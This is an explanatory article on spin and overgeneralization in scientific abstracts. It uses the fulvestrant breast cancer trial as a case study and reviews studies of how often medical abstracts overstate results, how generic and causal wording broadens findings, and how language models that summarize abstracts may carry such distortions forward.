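# Spin and overgeneralization in scientific abstracts and AI summaries

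## What are spin and overgeneralization, and how do they reach an AI's answer?

Spin is reporting that makes results look more favourable than they are, intentionally or not. Overgeneralization means stating a finding for more people, settings or times than the study supports. Both occur in abstracts, the short summaries that open research papers. Researchers have studied spin most closely in medicine, where doctors often choose treatments based on an abstract. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, now summarize papers and answer medical questions for students, doctors and researchers, so a distorted abstract can affect people who never read it.

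### What an abstract is for

An abstract is the only substantive part of an article that many databases index and many readers read, according to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). The committee writes rules that its member journals, and many others, ask authors to follow. Because of this reliance on abstracts, its *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025) say that an abstract should give the study's purpose, basic procedures, main findings with effect sizes, and principal conclusions. Authors should also note important limitations and "not overinterpret findings". The committee adds that the information in abstracts often differs from that in the text.

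Some readers stop at the abstract because they lack time. *PRISMA for Abstracts*, a guideline for summarizing systematic reviews (papers that gather and assess all the studies on a question), lists other reasons: a paywall, a slow internet connection, or a full text in a language the reader does not know. *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports* (Li, Abbade and colleagues, 2017) notes that people commonly use abstracts to help make decisions, especially when they cannot get the full report. *Analysis of queries sent to PubMed at the point of care* covers 3,205 searches that 94 hospital doctors made between October 2005 and January 2007 in PubMed, the main free index of biomedical papers. The doctors chose an abstract for further reading in 31% of the searches and a full text in 14%. More papers are free to read today, so the gap may have narrowed.

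### One trial, read closely

*Double-blind, randomized trial comparing the efficacy and tolerability of fulvestrant versus anastrozole* (Osborne, Pippen and colleagues, 2002) compared two hormone treatments in 400 postmenopausal women with advanced breast cancer that had progressed on earlier hormone treatment. The women were assigned to a drug at random, so any differences between the groups at the start were due to chance. One group received a monthly injection of fulvestrant, the newer drug, and the other took a daily anastrozole pill. Every woman also received a dummy version of the other treatment, and neither the women nor their doctors knew which was which.

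Trials measure many outcomes, and the more they measure, the more likely one is to look good by chance. If a treatment does nothing and researchers test 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Researchers therefore choose a primary outcome in advance, which is the result the trial is meant to test. In this trial, it was the time until the cancer progressed.

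The hazard ratio for that outcome was 0.92. The hazard is the rate, at any given moment, at which the cancer progresses in women whose cancer has not yet progressed. A ratio of 0.92 means the estimated rate was 8% lower on fulvestrant than on anastrozole. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

An estimate from 400 women depends a good deal on chance, and a confidence interval shows roughly how much. It gives a range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, and the method used to calculate it captures the true value in about 95 of 100 such trials. In this trial the 95.14% interval ran from 0.74 to 1.14, so fulvestrant might slow progression by about a quarter or speed it up by 14%. Because the interval contains 1, the result is nonsignificant, which means that the trial did not rule out "no difference" at the chosen threshold, but it came nowhere near proving that no difference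 exists.

Osborne and colleagues concluded that fulvestrant was "at least as effective as anastrozole", with efficacy results slightly favouring fulvestrant, and that it gave patients an additional treatment option. In 2014 a team led by Isabelle Boutron, whose definition of spin many later researchers adopted, included their abstract in a set of 30 spun abstracts from cancer trials. The team replaced the drug names with "treatment A" and "comparator B" and wrote a neutral version. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prints the two versions side by side. The neutral version's conclusion is that treatment A "was not more effective than comparator B".

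The table compares four possible conclusions with the interval.

| Conclusion | Hazard ratios that would make it true | Does an interval of 0.74 to 1.14 establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fulvestrant is more effective | Below 1 | No: values from 1 to 1.14 remain possible |
| Fulvestrant is at least as effective (published) | 1 or below | No: values above 1, up to 1.14, remain possible |
| Fulvestrant is not more effective (neutral rewrite) | 1 or above | No: values from 0.74 up to 1 remain possible |
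| The trial did not show which drug works better | Any: the sentence describes the trial | Yes |

The neutral rewrite is much safer for a doctor to act on, but taken literally, it also overstates the result. "Was not more effective" means that the treatment had no advantage, whereas the study only failed to find a difference.

The investigators designed this trial to show that fulvestrant was superior, and tested for noninferiority only retrospectively, when they pooled the data with those of a sister trial. The published wording still has a reasonable defence, because doctors sometimes want to know only that a new drug is not much worse than the old one, which a noninferiority trial can show. The designers of such a trial fix a margin in advance, the largest loss of effect they would accept, and then check whether the whole interval stays within it. An upper limit of 1.14 would pass with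 a margin of 1.25 but fail with a margin of 1.10. The abstract mentions no margin, so a reader of "at least as effective" can't tell how much worse the drug could still be.

Other numbers in the abstract make the favourable reading easier to accept. Median time to progression was 5.4 months on fulvestrant and 3.4 on anastrozole, which looks like a large gain. But the median is only the time by which half of a group has progressed, while the hazard ratio reflects the whole follow-up period. Among women whose tumours shrank, the median response lasted 19.0 months on fulvestrant and 10.8 on anastrozole. Only 17.5% of each group responded, about 70 women in all, and they were not selected at random. An analysis of duration that included all patients did significantly favour fulvestrant (ratio 1.35, interval 1.10 to 1.67), and the neutral version keeps this result. It was a secondary outcome,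 and the published conclusion relies on results of this kind.

Boutron's team changed some of the reported results as well as the tone. They removed the medians for responders and another favourable secondary result, and added two secondary results that the original abstract lacks: time to treatment failure (hazard ratio 0.96) and deaths (73 on fulvestrant, 65 on anastrozole). Anyone who tests readers with the two versions, as Yun and colleagues did with 22 language models, is therefore varying the evidence slightly as well as the wording.

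### Telling spin from overgeneralization, and both from their neighbours

Boutron defines spin as reporting strategies, "whatever their motive", that present a treatment as beneficial despite a nonsignificant primary outcome, or that distract the reader from nonsignificant results. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) quotes this definition as the basis for much later work. Definitions varied across the 35 studies of spin it reviewed. Most concerned distorted interpretation, or conclusions more favourable than the results. Three concerned causal language that the study design could not justify, and three concerned overinterpretation or inappropriate extrapolation. Extrapolation is close to overgeneralization, so spin and overgeneralization overlap in the literature as well as in practice.

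Another abstract from Boutron's set shows spin without overgeneralization. The trial tested whether an added procedure, "intervention A", helped doctors find precancerous changes of the cervix during colposcopy, an examination under magnification. Overall, doctors found such changes in 21.8% of women with the procedure and 19.9% without it, a nonsignificant difference (P = 0.143). The published abstract emphasized women with mildly abnormal test results, for whom the figures were 14.4% and 11.4%, and concluded that the procedure brought a "clinically meaningful increase" in detection for those women. That conclusion is more favourable than the main result supports, but it doesn't overgeneralize, because it applies only to the group in which the difference was seen.

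An abstract can overgeneralize without spin. In a hypothetical small trial at one clinic, 12 of 60 patients over 75 became dizzy on a blood pressure drug, compared with 3 of 60 on a placebo. The abstract reads, "The drug causes dizziness." The numbers are sound and the sentence doesn't make the drug look better than it is, but it leaves out the age group, the clinic and the word "some". Such a sentence is a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category with no quantifier, and a reader could take it to include 30-year-olds.

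If someone shortened the colposcopy conclusion to "the procedure increases detection in women referred for colposcopy", it would be both spin and overgeneralization. It would be spin because the claimed benefit would be based on a favourable selection of the results, and overgeneralization because the claim would include women in whom the trial had not shown that benefit.

Spin differs from fabrication because the figures in a spun abstract may all be correct. It doesn't imply dishonesty either. *“Spin” in wound care research* (Lockyer et al., 2013) quotes Boutron's view that spin may come from ignorance, unconscious bias or "wilful intent to deceive", and a reader usually cannot tell which. Some spin is little more than habitual wording. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, a review of 71 trials in a bone marrow cancer, found authors describing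 nonsignificant results as "encouraging" or as a "trend toward improvement".

Spin affects how published results are presented, while publication bias affects which studies get published. Studies with disappointing results are less likely to appear, so someone could read every published abstract carefully and still form too favorable a view of a drug. Journals try to prevent this by requiring researchers to register a trial publicly before it begins. Registration also exposes a related practice called outcome reporting bias, in which researchers leave some of the outcomes they had planned to measure out of the paper.

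Language models can also invent a trial, a figure or a reference, which is often called hallucination. A user can catch many of these errors by looking up the source. But that check doesn't protect against a spun abstract, because the paper is real and the model has quoted it correctly.

### From the results to a belief

A claim about a treatment passes through several texts before anyone believes it. It begins as numbers in the results section, which the authors interpret in the discussion. They compress both sections into an abstract of a few hundred words, where qualifications are easy to cut. A language model may compress the abstract again. Finally, a reader comes to believe the claim, or the model does, in the practical sense that it will assert the claim with some confidence when a user asks. The wording can grow stronger at any of these steps, and a researcher can measure the change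 at each step by comparing a text with the one before it.

The fulvestrant claim spread in a similar way without AI. *Fulvestrant is an effective and well-tolerated endocrine therapy for postmenopausal women* (Vergote and Robertson, 2004) reviewed the trial together with its sister trial from Europe, South Africa and Australia. Across the 851 patients, the hazard ratio was 0.95, with a confidence interval of 0.82 to 1.10. This is stronger evidence that the drugs perform similarly than the first trial provided alone. But the review has "at least as effective" in its abstract and "equal efficacy" in its last sentence. The interval does not establish equality, because it still allows a 10% higher rate of progression.

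*Fulvestrant*, the US National Cancer Institute's summary of the same two trials for the public, opens by calling the drug "as effective as" anastrozole. It later reports that fulvestrant delayed progression by 5.4 months on average, compared with 3.4 for anastrozole. Those figures were the median times until the cancer progressed. Neither trial had an untreated group, so neither could measure how long a drug delayed progression. Summaries can also restore qualifications. The next sentence in this one explains that the difference was not statistically significant and could have occurred by chance, which is plainer than anything in the original abstract.

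Abstracts reach a language model by two routes. One is pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which developers run the model over very large amounts of text. At each point the model predicts what comes next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more likely. This procedure doesn't compare the continuation with trial data. If an abstract, a review and a public web page all contain the phrase "as effective as anastrozole", the model is trained on it three times, even though all three sources rely on overlapping groups of patients. After training, the model's numbers still reflect those texts, but the model usually has no record of which text had which effect.

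The other route is retrieval, in which software searches a database or the web for documents relevant to a user's question and passes them, or excerpts from them, to the model, which then writes its answer. A user or another program can go back to the full paper if the search tool can reach it, but often only the abstract is available. About a decade ago, *Europe PMC*, a free archive for the life sciences, held some 24 million PubMed records and 3 million full-text articles, according to its managers. Open access has expanded since then, and one archive's contents are weak evidence of what text any company's model has processed. But they do suggest how a system that collects whatever is free could end up with far more abstracts than full papers.

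The two routes need different remedies. A developer can quickly change which documents a retrieval system fetches. A claim the model learned in pretraining is harder to correct, and it may also affect how the model interprets the retrieved documents.

### Faithfulness and calibration

A summary is faithful if it agrees with the text it summarizes, whether or not that text is right. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) used this standard in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They counted a model's summary as an overgeneralization when it contained a broader conclusion than the original, for instance when a past-tense result about a study's participants became a present-tense statement about patients in general, or a finding became a recommendation. They did not assess whether the original conclusion was warranted. A claim in a model's summary that is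 broader than the claim in its source is an algorithmic overgeneralization, whether or not the source is sound.

A person or model is calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often their claims are true. About 80% of the claims they make with 80% confidence should be true, and likewise at every other confidence level. Testing whether a model is calibrated requires many claims and an independent way to find out which of them are true.

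A faithful summary of a spun abstract repeats the spin. Suppose a user pastes the fulvestrant abstract into a chatbot and asks for a one-sentence summary. "Fulvestrant is at least as effective as anastrozole" summarizes the authors' conclusion almost perfectly, but it would mislead a patient choosing between the drugs. The data support "The trial did not show which drug works better," but a strict grader of summaries might mark that sentence down because it departs from the authors' conclusion.

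The model can avoid part of the conflict by keeping the attribution. "Osborne and colleagues concluded that fulvestrant was at least as effective" is both faithful and true, since they did conclude that. Without the attribution, the sentence becomes a claim about two drugs, which needs better support than one nonsignificant trial.

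## How often do abstracts claim more than their papers support?

Boutron's team picked the fulvestrant abstract because it contained spin, so it can't show how common spin is. Researchers who check samples of randomized trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome usually find spin in about half to two-thirds of abstracts. The few who have sampled trials regardless of outcome found it in about 10% to 35%. Main texts contain spin about as often as abstracts do.

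### What the studies compare

Published rates of inaccurate or misleading abstracts range from 4% to 97%, partly because researchers make different comparisons. Some check the figures in an abstract against those in the body of the paper. Some check whether a study's conclusion follows from its results, which measures spin directly. Others compare a conference abstract with the paper that the same researchers published later.

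Li and colleagues reviewed 17 studies and reported a median inconsistency of 39%. This figure combines different kinds of comparison, so it is not the share of abstracts that overstate their papers. Only six of the studies compared an abstract with the paper it belongs to, while the other eleven dealt with conference abstracts. What counted as inconsistent also varied between studies. The highest rate, 78%, is the share of cancer conference abstracts that gave a different number of analysed patients from the later paper. In a study of paediatric research, 59% of conference abstracts had a different sample size from the paper, but only 5% differed in their conclusion about whether the treatment worked.

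A conference abstract often describes a study that is still under way, so a difference between the abstract and the later paper may only mean that the researchers finished the study. *Discrepancies between Abstracts Presented at International Association for Dental Research Annual Sessions* compares 114 dental abstracts with the later papers. It found differences in 96% of cases, but these were often minor, such as a new title (81%) or a different number of authors (43%). The conclusion changed in 39%. The sample size changed in 43 cases and grew in 30 of them. Some changes might make the paper less reliable than the abstract. Li and colleagues cite one team's suspicion that researchers had excluded more patients, or handled dropouts differently, to publish a more favourable result.

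### Figures that do not match the paper

Pitkin, Branagan and Burmeister (1999), in *Accuracy of Data in Abstracts of Published Research Articles*, took 44 articles from each of six general medical journals, including *JAMA*, the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and tried to trace every piece of information in each abstract to its source in the article. They counted an abstract as deficient if it gave a figure that differed from the one in the article or didn't appear there. Of the 264 abstracts, 104 (39%) were deficient, with rates ranging from 18% to 68% across the journals.

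Many of the errors were trivial. One abstract described "42 consecutive patients" when the article reported 44, of whom 42 had agreed to take part. In a more serious error, an abstract gave 15-year survival as 48% when the article gave 58%, which made the patients' outlook look worse. Pitkin and colleagues counted mismatches in either direction, so their results are better evidence of carelessness than of exaggeration.

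A similar check found fewer problems in psychology journals. Harris and colleagues (2002), as reported in Li and colleagues' review, examined 400 articles from eight American Psychological Association journals. They found that 13% of abstracts contained information that did not match the article or claims that did not appear in it, and the rate was no higher than 18% in any journal. Ward and colleagues (2004) found deficiencies in 61% of 243 abstracts from six pharmacy journals, but they also counted information in the wrong place and departures from the journal's instructions.

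A figure in an abstract can match the paper and still be wrong. In *Believability of relative risks and odds ratios in abstracts*, Gøtzsche (2006) examined P values. A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect, and results below 0.05 usually count as significant. The P value was between 0.04 and 0.05 in 29 trials, but between 0.05 and 0.06 in only 5. Without selection, the two counts should be much closer. Journals may have rejected papers that just missed the threshold, or researchers may have tried several analyses and put the significant one in the abstract. Gøtzsche could check 23 of the significant results and found that four were wrong and five doubtful.

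### Conclusions that go beyond the results

Boutron's team introduced a widely used method for counting spin in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010). The team collected 72 trials, published in December 2006, whose primary outcome was nonsignificant. Spin is easier to judge in these trials because each was meant to show a difference in one named outcome and did not. The team checked each section for a list of spin strategies, such as emphasizing a different result that was significant. They found spin in the results section of 38% of the abstracts and in the conclusions of 58%.

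Later samples of such trials give similar figures. Khan, Lateef and colleagues (2019), in *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, read 93 trials from six leading journals and found spin in the conclusions of 48% of the abstracts, and in the results or conclusions of 57%. Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, found it in 35 of 66 allergy and immunology abstracts (53%). The review by Chiu and colleagues reports a median of 60.5% for abstracts of such trials, with individual measurements from 40% to 68%. These teams studied different specialties in different years, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the problem is widespread.

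But these percentages apply only to trials with nonsignificant primary results. Khan and colleagues started with 229 trials that had a clear primary outcome, and examined only the 93 with a nonsignificant result. They found spin in 53 of those abstracts, so the share for all 229 trials must be at least 23%. It could be higher, since some of the other 136 abstracts may have contained spin too.

A 2026 review of myeloma trials, *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, found spin in 14 of 22 reports with a nonsignificant primary outcome (64%) and in 9 of 46 with a significant one (20%). Across all 71 trials, including three the researchers could not classify, the rate was 35%. The odds of spin were 14 to 8 in the nonsignificant group and 9 to 37 in the significant group. This gives an odds ratio of about 7, although the share of reports with spin was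 only about three times as large. Odds ratios are always further from 1 than the ratio of the shares, and the gap is wide when the event is common. After adjustment for funding, trial phase and other factors, the odds ratio was still about 7, but with so few trials the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 33.

Chiu and colleagues found only two measurements of how often spin appears in abstracts of superiority trials, whether or not the trials succeeded. The rates were 10% and 23%. Coders may also miss exaggeration in successful trials, because many coders use a checklist that Boutron's team designed for trials with nonsignificant results. For example, if a trial meets its primary outcome but the benefit is too small for patients to notice, the abstract could call the drug "highly effective" without breaking any rule about nonsignificant results.

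Much of the spin is mild. Khan and colleagues found spin in 41 abstract conclusions and rated 30 of them at the lowest level, which typically means that the authors acknowledged the nonsignificant result and then emphasized something more favorable. In the myeloma review, the conclusion agreed with the primary result in 63 of the 71 trials, so at least 17 of the 25 reports with spin had a conclusion that matched the primary result.

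Some abstracts make the opposite error. *Reporting and interpretation of results from clinical trials* (2019) covers 94 trials, published in four leading medical journals, that found no significant difference. For 54% of the treatment comparisons, the abstract concluded that the treatment had no benefit, which overstates the result as the neutral rewrite of the fulvestrant abstract did. Only 3 of the 94 reports mentioned uncertainty when stating their conclusions.

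### How authors spin a result

*Published patterns of spin in biomedical literature* (Su, van der Linden and colleagues, 2021) sorts spin into misleading reporting, misleading interpretation and inappropriate extrapolation.

An abstract can mislead readers through its choice of results. The most common form of this in the abstracts of Khan's cardiovascular trials was a focus on significant secondary outcomes, which appeared in 14% of them. In one myeloma trial, the researchers changed the design partway through and could no longer assess their primary outcome, the time patients lived without their cancer progressing. The abstract led with the 51.7% response rate and called the regimen "encouraging", although the cancer typically progressed after 4.4 months.

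Authors can also pick out a subgroup of patients, as in the colposcopy abstract, or compare patients with their own earlier condition instead of with the control group. Suppose average pain falls from 7 to 5 on a new treatment and from 7 to 5.2 on a placebo. An abstract could truthfully report that pain fell significantly on the treatment, even though it fell only 0.2 points more than on the placebo. Khan and colleagues found such within-group comparisons in the results sections of 9% of abstracts.

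Leaving out harms has a similar effect. According to Chiu and colleagues, nine reports from ten trials of implantable defibrillators, devices that correct dangerous heart rhythms, did not discuss complications.

In misleading interpretation, authors may report all the right numbers but read too much into them. In several of the reports in Chiu's review, the most common practice was treating a nonsignificant difference as proof that two treatments are equally good, as happened with fulvestrant. Authors may also explain away a disappointing result. In one of the myeloma trials, the hazard ratio for progression was 0.847 with a P value of 0.477, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The authors attributed the result to "immature" survival data and "baseline imbalances", and still described the regimen as an important option. Those problems may have been real, but they only make the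 treatment's benefit less certain.

Causal language is the most common form of spin in studies without random assignment. Lazarus and colleagues (2015), whose work Chiu's team reviewed, found it in 53% of 128 abstracts of such studies. An example is "X facilitates the rapid recovery of Y". But if doctors chose which patients received X, they may have chosen healthier ones who would have recovered quickly anyway.

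Inappropriate extrapolation means applying a result beyond what the study supports, often by turning it into advice. In a sample of observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without assigning treatments, 56% of papers made a recommendation for clinical practice. Of those, 86% did not mention that a randomized trial should come first. A generic statement about a whole group can also extend a finding beyond the study.

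Spin also appears in the abstracts of systematic reviews, which Chiu and colleagues recommend as the basis for medical guidelines to protect against spin in single studies. *Assessment of “Spin” in the abstracts of systematic reviews* (Balogun, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found spin in 28 of 54 review abstracts (52%) from leading journals of shoulder, elbow and hand surgery. Most of these abstracts claimed a benefit without allowing for missing results (27 cases) or for a high risk of bias in the reviewed studies (22 cases). Only 2 selectively emphasised favourable results. The sample contained only reviews that reported a significant difference in the abstract, so 52% may be too high for reviews in general.

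### Is the main text more sober?

The table shows how often researchers found spin in abstracts and in full papers, and how often they rated the conclusions as "high-level" spin. High-level spin generally means the authors did not acknowledge the nonsignificant primary outcome, expressed no uncertainty and did not call for further trials. The wound-care figures come from *“Spin” in wound care research*, which also gives Boutron's overall percentages.

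| Trials with spin assessed | Any spin: abstract | Any spin: main text | High-level spin: abstract conclusions | High-level spin: main-text conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boutron's sample, 72 trials | 68% | 61% | – | – |
| Wound care, 28 trials | 63% | 71% | 22% | 11% |
| Khan and colleagues, 93 trials | 57% | 67% | 5% | 9% |
| Chiu and colleagues, earlier reports combined | 56.8% (median) | 56.5% (median) | 30% | 22% |

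Chiu's two medians are nearly identical, but they come from different sets of measurements, and some of the underlying reports covered only abstracts or only main texts. The other rows compare abstracts and main texts from the same trials. Spin was slightly less common in main texts in one sample and slightly more common in two. Main texts also have more sections in which a coder can find spin, so comparing only the conclusions is fairer. Spin was common in both, appearing in the conclusions of 59% of abstracts and 61% of main texts in the wound-care trials, and 48% and 54% in the cardiovascular ones.

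Abstracts may still contain more high-level spin than main texts. Chiu and colleagues found it in 141 of 474 abstract conclusions (30%) and 75 of 346 main-text conclusions (22%). Khan found the opposite, but only 5 abstracts and 8 main texts had high-level spin. Adding Khan's trials to Chiu's totals gives 26% for abstracts and 19% for main texts. In the wound-care trials, authors were more likely to admit the nonsignificant result or recommend further trials in the main text, where they had more space.

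Ochodo and colleagues (2013) examined 126 studies of diagnostic tests and judged 23% of the abstracts overly optimistic, either because they reported only the best results or because their conclusions or recommendations were stronger than those in the full text. In one paper on histoplasmosis, a fungal infection, the researchers concluded in the main text that a test "appears to be a useful method" and that more studies were needed. In the abstract, they called it "an objective test for histoplasmosis" that complements existing ones, and didn't mention the need for more studies.

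The clearest advantage of a full text is that it contains more results. The wound-care review includes another 43 trials with no stated primary outcome. In the main text, 74% reported at least one nonsignificant result, but only 28% did so in the abstract. Meanwhile, 86% of the abstracts claimed a favourable effect. Some of the drop from 74% to 28% would occur without bias, because the main texts reported a median of nine outcomes and the abstracts three. If three of nine outcomes were chosen at random and only one of the nine was nonsignificant, it would appear in the abstract a third of the time. If three were nonsignificant, the abstract would include at least one 76% of the time. The size of the bias therefore depends on how many nonsignificant results each paper had, but people who read only the abstract miss the omitted results whether or not bias caused the omission.

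The full paper usually includes the outcomes omitted from the abstract, the confidence intervals and the details of the method, which are enough to check the conclusion. But the paper's own conclusion is often no more careful than the abstract's, so a reader or language model that skips from the abstract to the last paragraph may encounter the same spin again.

### Outside medicine

There is much less evidence from other fields, partly because spin is harder to define there. Machine-learning researchers may test a system on a dozen benchmarks, and economists may run many versions of an analysis, often without naming one main result in advance. Reviewers checking for spin then have no primary outcome to compare with the conclusion.

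*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) instead measured how confidently authors state their main claim in different parts of a paper, using a language model, GPT-OSS 120B, to rate papers from eight journals. In six of the journals, authors were least confident in the discussion and most confident in either the abstract or the conclusions. In the other two, *Humanities* and *Social Sciences*, their confidence was similar throughout. This fits the medical evidence that authors put many of their doubts in the discussion, but the ratings don't show how much confidence the data justified.

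*RIGOURATE* (2026) describes a way to test whether a paper's evidence supports its claims. A panel of language models picks out the authors' own claims. Models then find the passages, figures and tables in the rest of the paper that bear on each claim, and estimate how far they support it. The method doesn't need a primary outcome, so researchers could use it in many fields. They could also apply it to far more papers than human coders can read. But the results depend on how well the models assess evidence, and the wording of the claims might bias their estimates.

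### How far the counts depend on the coder

Two careful people can disagree about whether a sentence is spin. Researchers usually have two coders work independently and report their agreement as kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was between 0.62 and 0.76 for the wound-care trials, between 0.64 and 0.79 for the cardiovascular trials, and 0.76 for Balogun's reviews. If both coders find spin in half of all abstracts, a kappa of 0.76 means that they agree on 88% of them. That is good enough to establish that spin is common, but not to draw strong conclusions from a difference of a few percentage points between two samples. Totals can also differ within a paper, as when Khan and colleagues count 45 abstract conclusions with spin in one part and 41 in another.

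Agreement between coders also doesn't show that they are right, since two people can consistently apply the same overly broad rule. Of the 34 reports in Chiu's review that assessed published papers, 23 used a checklist their own authors had made, and only 11 had tested theirs in a pilot or for reliability. The coders were unaware of details such as the author, funder or journal in only two reports. Knowing that a manufacturer paid for a trial could easily make a coder more suspicious of its wording.

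The highest recent figures depend heavily on what the checklist counts as spin. *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials* reports spin in 88% of 147 small preliminary trials in hip and knee replacement. Such trials are meant to find out whether a larger trial is practical, and the researchers counted it as spin if a paper stressed the treatment's benefits instead, which 82% did. Only 27% presented nonsignificant or unfeasible results as effective or feasible, which is closer to what Boutron meant by spin.

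*Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* reports an even higher rate. The most common fault in its 160 trials was failing to mention adverse events, which occurred in 90% of abstracts. Omitting harms can mislead readers, but a checklist limited to claims about benefit would not count it. The broad definition of spin only partly explains the high rate, because 77% of the abstracts also presented nonsignificant primary outcomes as evidence that the treatment worked.

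### What might cause it

The most charitable explanation for overclaiming in abstracts is word limits. *CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts*, a 2008 guideline, acknowledges that limited space restricts what authors can include. Li and colleagues suggest more flexible limits, as does *Reporting quality of abstracts and inconsistencies with full text articles*, which found low reporting quality in 55 paediatric orthopaedic papers. A word limit can explain why six of nine outcomes are missing, but not why the remaining ones tend to be favourable, or why spin is just as common in the main text, where authors have thousands of words. An accurate statement such as "The trial did not show which drug works better" is also no longer than most of the claims it would replace.

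Commercial funding doesn't reliably predict spin, though many people suspect it. Chiu and colleagues combined seven reports covering 1,110 studies and found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.08 times as likely as others to contain spin. The confidence interval was 0.87 to 1.34, so the results are compatible with anything from somewhat less spin to a third more. In some cases, though, the intent to spin is documented. Researchers who examined a drug company's internal papers found an email with the subject line "spinning Serpell", after the lead investigator of a study, in which the writer asked how to make an analysis "sound better than it looks on the graphs".

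Individual samples conflict on whether spin is related to funding. Spin appeared in the abstract conclusions of 8 of 9 industry-funded wound-care trials and 6 of 10 with nonprofit funding. Khan and colleagues found no association with funding or with authors' declared conflicts of interest. In the myeloma review, spin appeared in 67% of nonprofit-funded trials and 26% of those with industry or mixed funding. A likely reason is that 81% of the purely industry-funded trials met their primary outcome, compared with 42% of the nonprofit ones, so fewer of them had a missed primary outcome to spin. The difference by funding was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for this and other factors.

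A nonsignificant primary outcome is the one factor that several studies have linked to spin. That fits the idea that researchers have a stake in positive results, whoever pays them. Su and colleagues suggest that spin may make a paper more attractive to journals and to researchers who might cite it. So far, the evidence doesn't show that spin attracts citations. Among the cardiovascular trials, papers with more spin had slightly fewer citations per year (a correlation of −0.20 for spin in the abstract), and Balogun's team found no significant association. But this evidence is weak, because *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, whose papers attract many citations, also had less spin in their abstracts than one of the specialist journals. It also leaves out rejected papers, so it can't show whether spin helps a paper get published.

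Reporting guidelines are the usual remedy. According to the CONSORT guideline, an abstract should accurately reflect the article and contain nothing that the article lacks, and leaving out important contrary results, such as side effects, could seriously mislead readers. Li and colleagues found little evidence on whether such checklists make abstracts more consistent with their papers. In a randomized trial, Pitkin and Branagan found that giving authors specific instructions on abstract accuracy when they revised their manuscripts didn't help. Structured abstracts, which have separate headings for methods, results and conclusions, also made no visible difference to the errors in the six journals Pitkin studied.

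Pitkin and colleagues concluded that journal staff should check every item in an abstract against the article. This would catch a survival rate given as 48% instead of 58%, but not a claim of equivalence that appears in both the abstract and the article, because the editor would also have to ask whether the trial could have shown equivalence.

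## How does wording make a finding sound broader than the study?

An author can make a finding sound broader without changing or omitting any numbers. Suppose researchers follow 400 people aged 65 to 80 at one clinic for five years. Half of them choose to walk every day and half don't. Of the 200 walkers, 30 (15%) have a fall, compared with 50 (25%) of the others. If the two groups had the same underlying risk, a difference at least this large would turn up in about one study in 80.

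The table shows five ways to report this result.

| Wording | What it adds | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantified past tense: "In this study, 15% of daily walkers fell, compared with 25% of other participants" | Nothing beyond the data | Accurate records of who walked and who fell |
| Hedged: "The study suggests that older adults who walk daily fall less often" | People outside the clinic, with a sign that the claim is uncertain | A reason to think the participants resemble other older adults |
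| Generic: "Older adults who walk daily fall less often" | Confidence: the sentence no longer mentions a study | Similar results from several studies in different places |
| Causal: "Daily walking prevents falls in older adults" | A prediction that people who start walking will fall less | Randomized trials, or observational evidence that rules out other explanations |
| Recommendation: "Older adults should walk every day" | A judgment that the benefit outweighs the costs and risks for nearly everyone | Evidence on the size of the benefit, on harms, and on what happens when people get this advice |

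The hedged sentence already contains the generic claim. Anyone who deletes "The study suggests that" to shorten it makes a much more confident claim, perhaps without meaning to.

Authors don't have to make these changes in this order. After a randomized trial at the same clinic, they could write "Walking reduced falls among the participants", which is causal but narrow. The original study supports neither the causal claim nor the recommendation, even if the authors limit both to its participants.

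### What a generic leaves open

A quantifier such as "some", "most" or "15%" shows how much of a group a statement covers. A generic statement, or generic, has no quantifier, and no fixed proportion makes it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* notes that people accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only about 1% of ticks do, but reject "humans are right-handed", although more than 90% of humans are. Researchers still disagree about why. According to *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues, 2026), some theories explain people's acceptance of a generic by how useful it is to know, and others by how common the feature is in the groups concerned.

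People accept generics on little evidence and then draw strong conclusions from them. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, describe experiments about invented animals called lorches. Participants often accepted "Lorches have purple feathers" even when fewer than half of lorches had them. But participants told only that the sentence was true guessed that over 90% did. If medical claims work the same way, a researcher might write "The drug relieves pain" because it helped 40% of patients, and a reader might expect it to help almost everyone. However, a doctor has some idea of how often drugs work and can correct for this, whereas the participants had no prior knowledge of lorches.

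A generic statement in a scientific paper may not be about individuals. Lemeire (2024), in *Why Use Generic Language in Science?*, discusses a paper titled "Americans overestimate social class mobility". The study compared Americans' average estimate with the actual level. An average can be too high even when most people guess too low. If the right answer is 10 and five people guess 9, 9, 9, 20 and 20, the average is 13.4, but three of the five have underestimated.

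### What a causal verb adds

The walking study can't support "Daily walking prevents falls" because the walkers may have been healthier from the start. Suppose 10% of steady people and 35% of frail people fall, whether or not they walk. If 40 of the 200 walkers and 120 of the 200 non-walkers are frail, 30 walkers and 50 non-walkers will fall. These totals match the study's, even though walking has no effect on anyone's risk in this example.

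Researchers can adjust directly for a difference such as frailty only if they measured it. Random assignment deals with both measured and unmeasured differences. Observational evidence can sometimes justify a causal claim too. Scientists accept that smoking causes lung cancer, even though no trial has randomly assigned people to decades of smoking, because many kinds of evidence agree and the rival explanations have failed.

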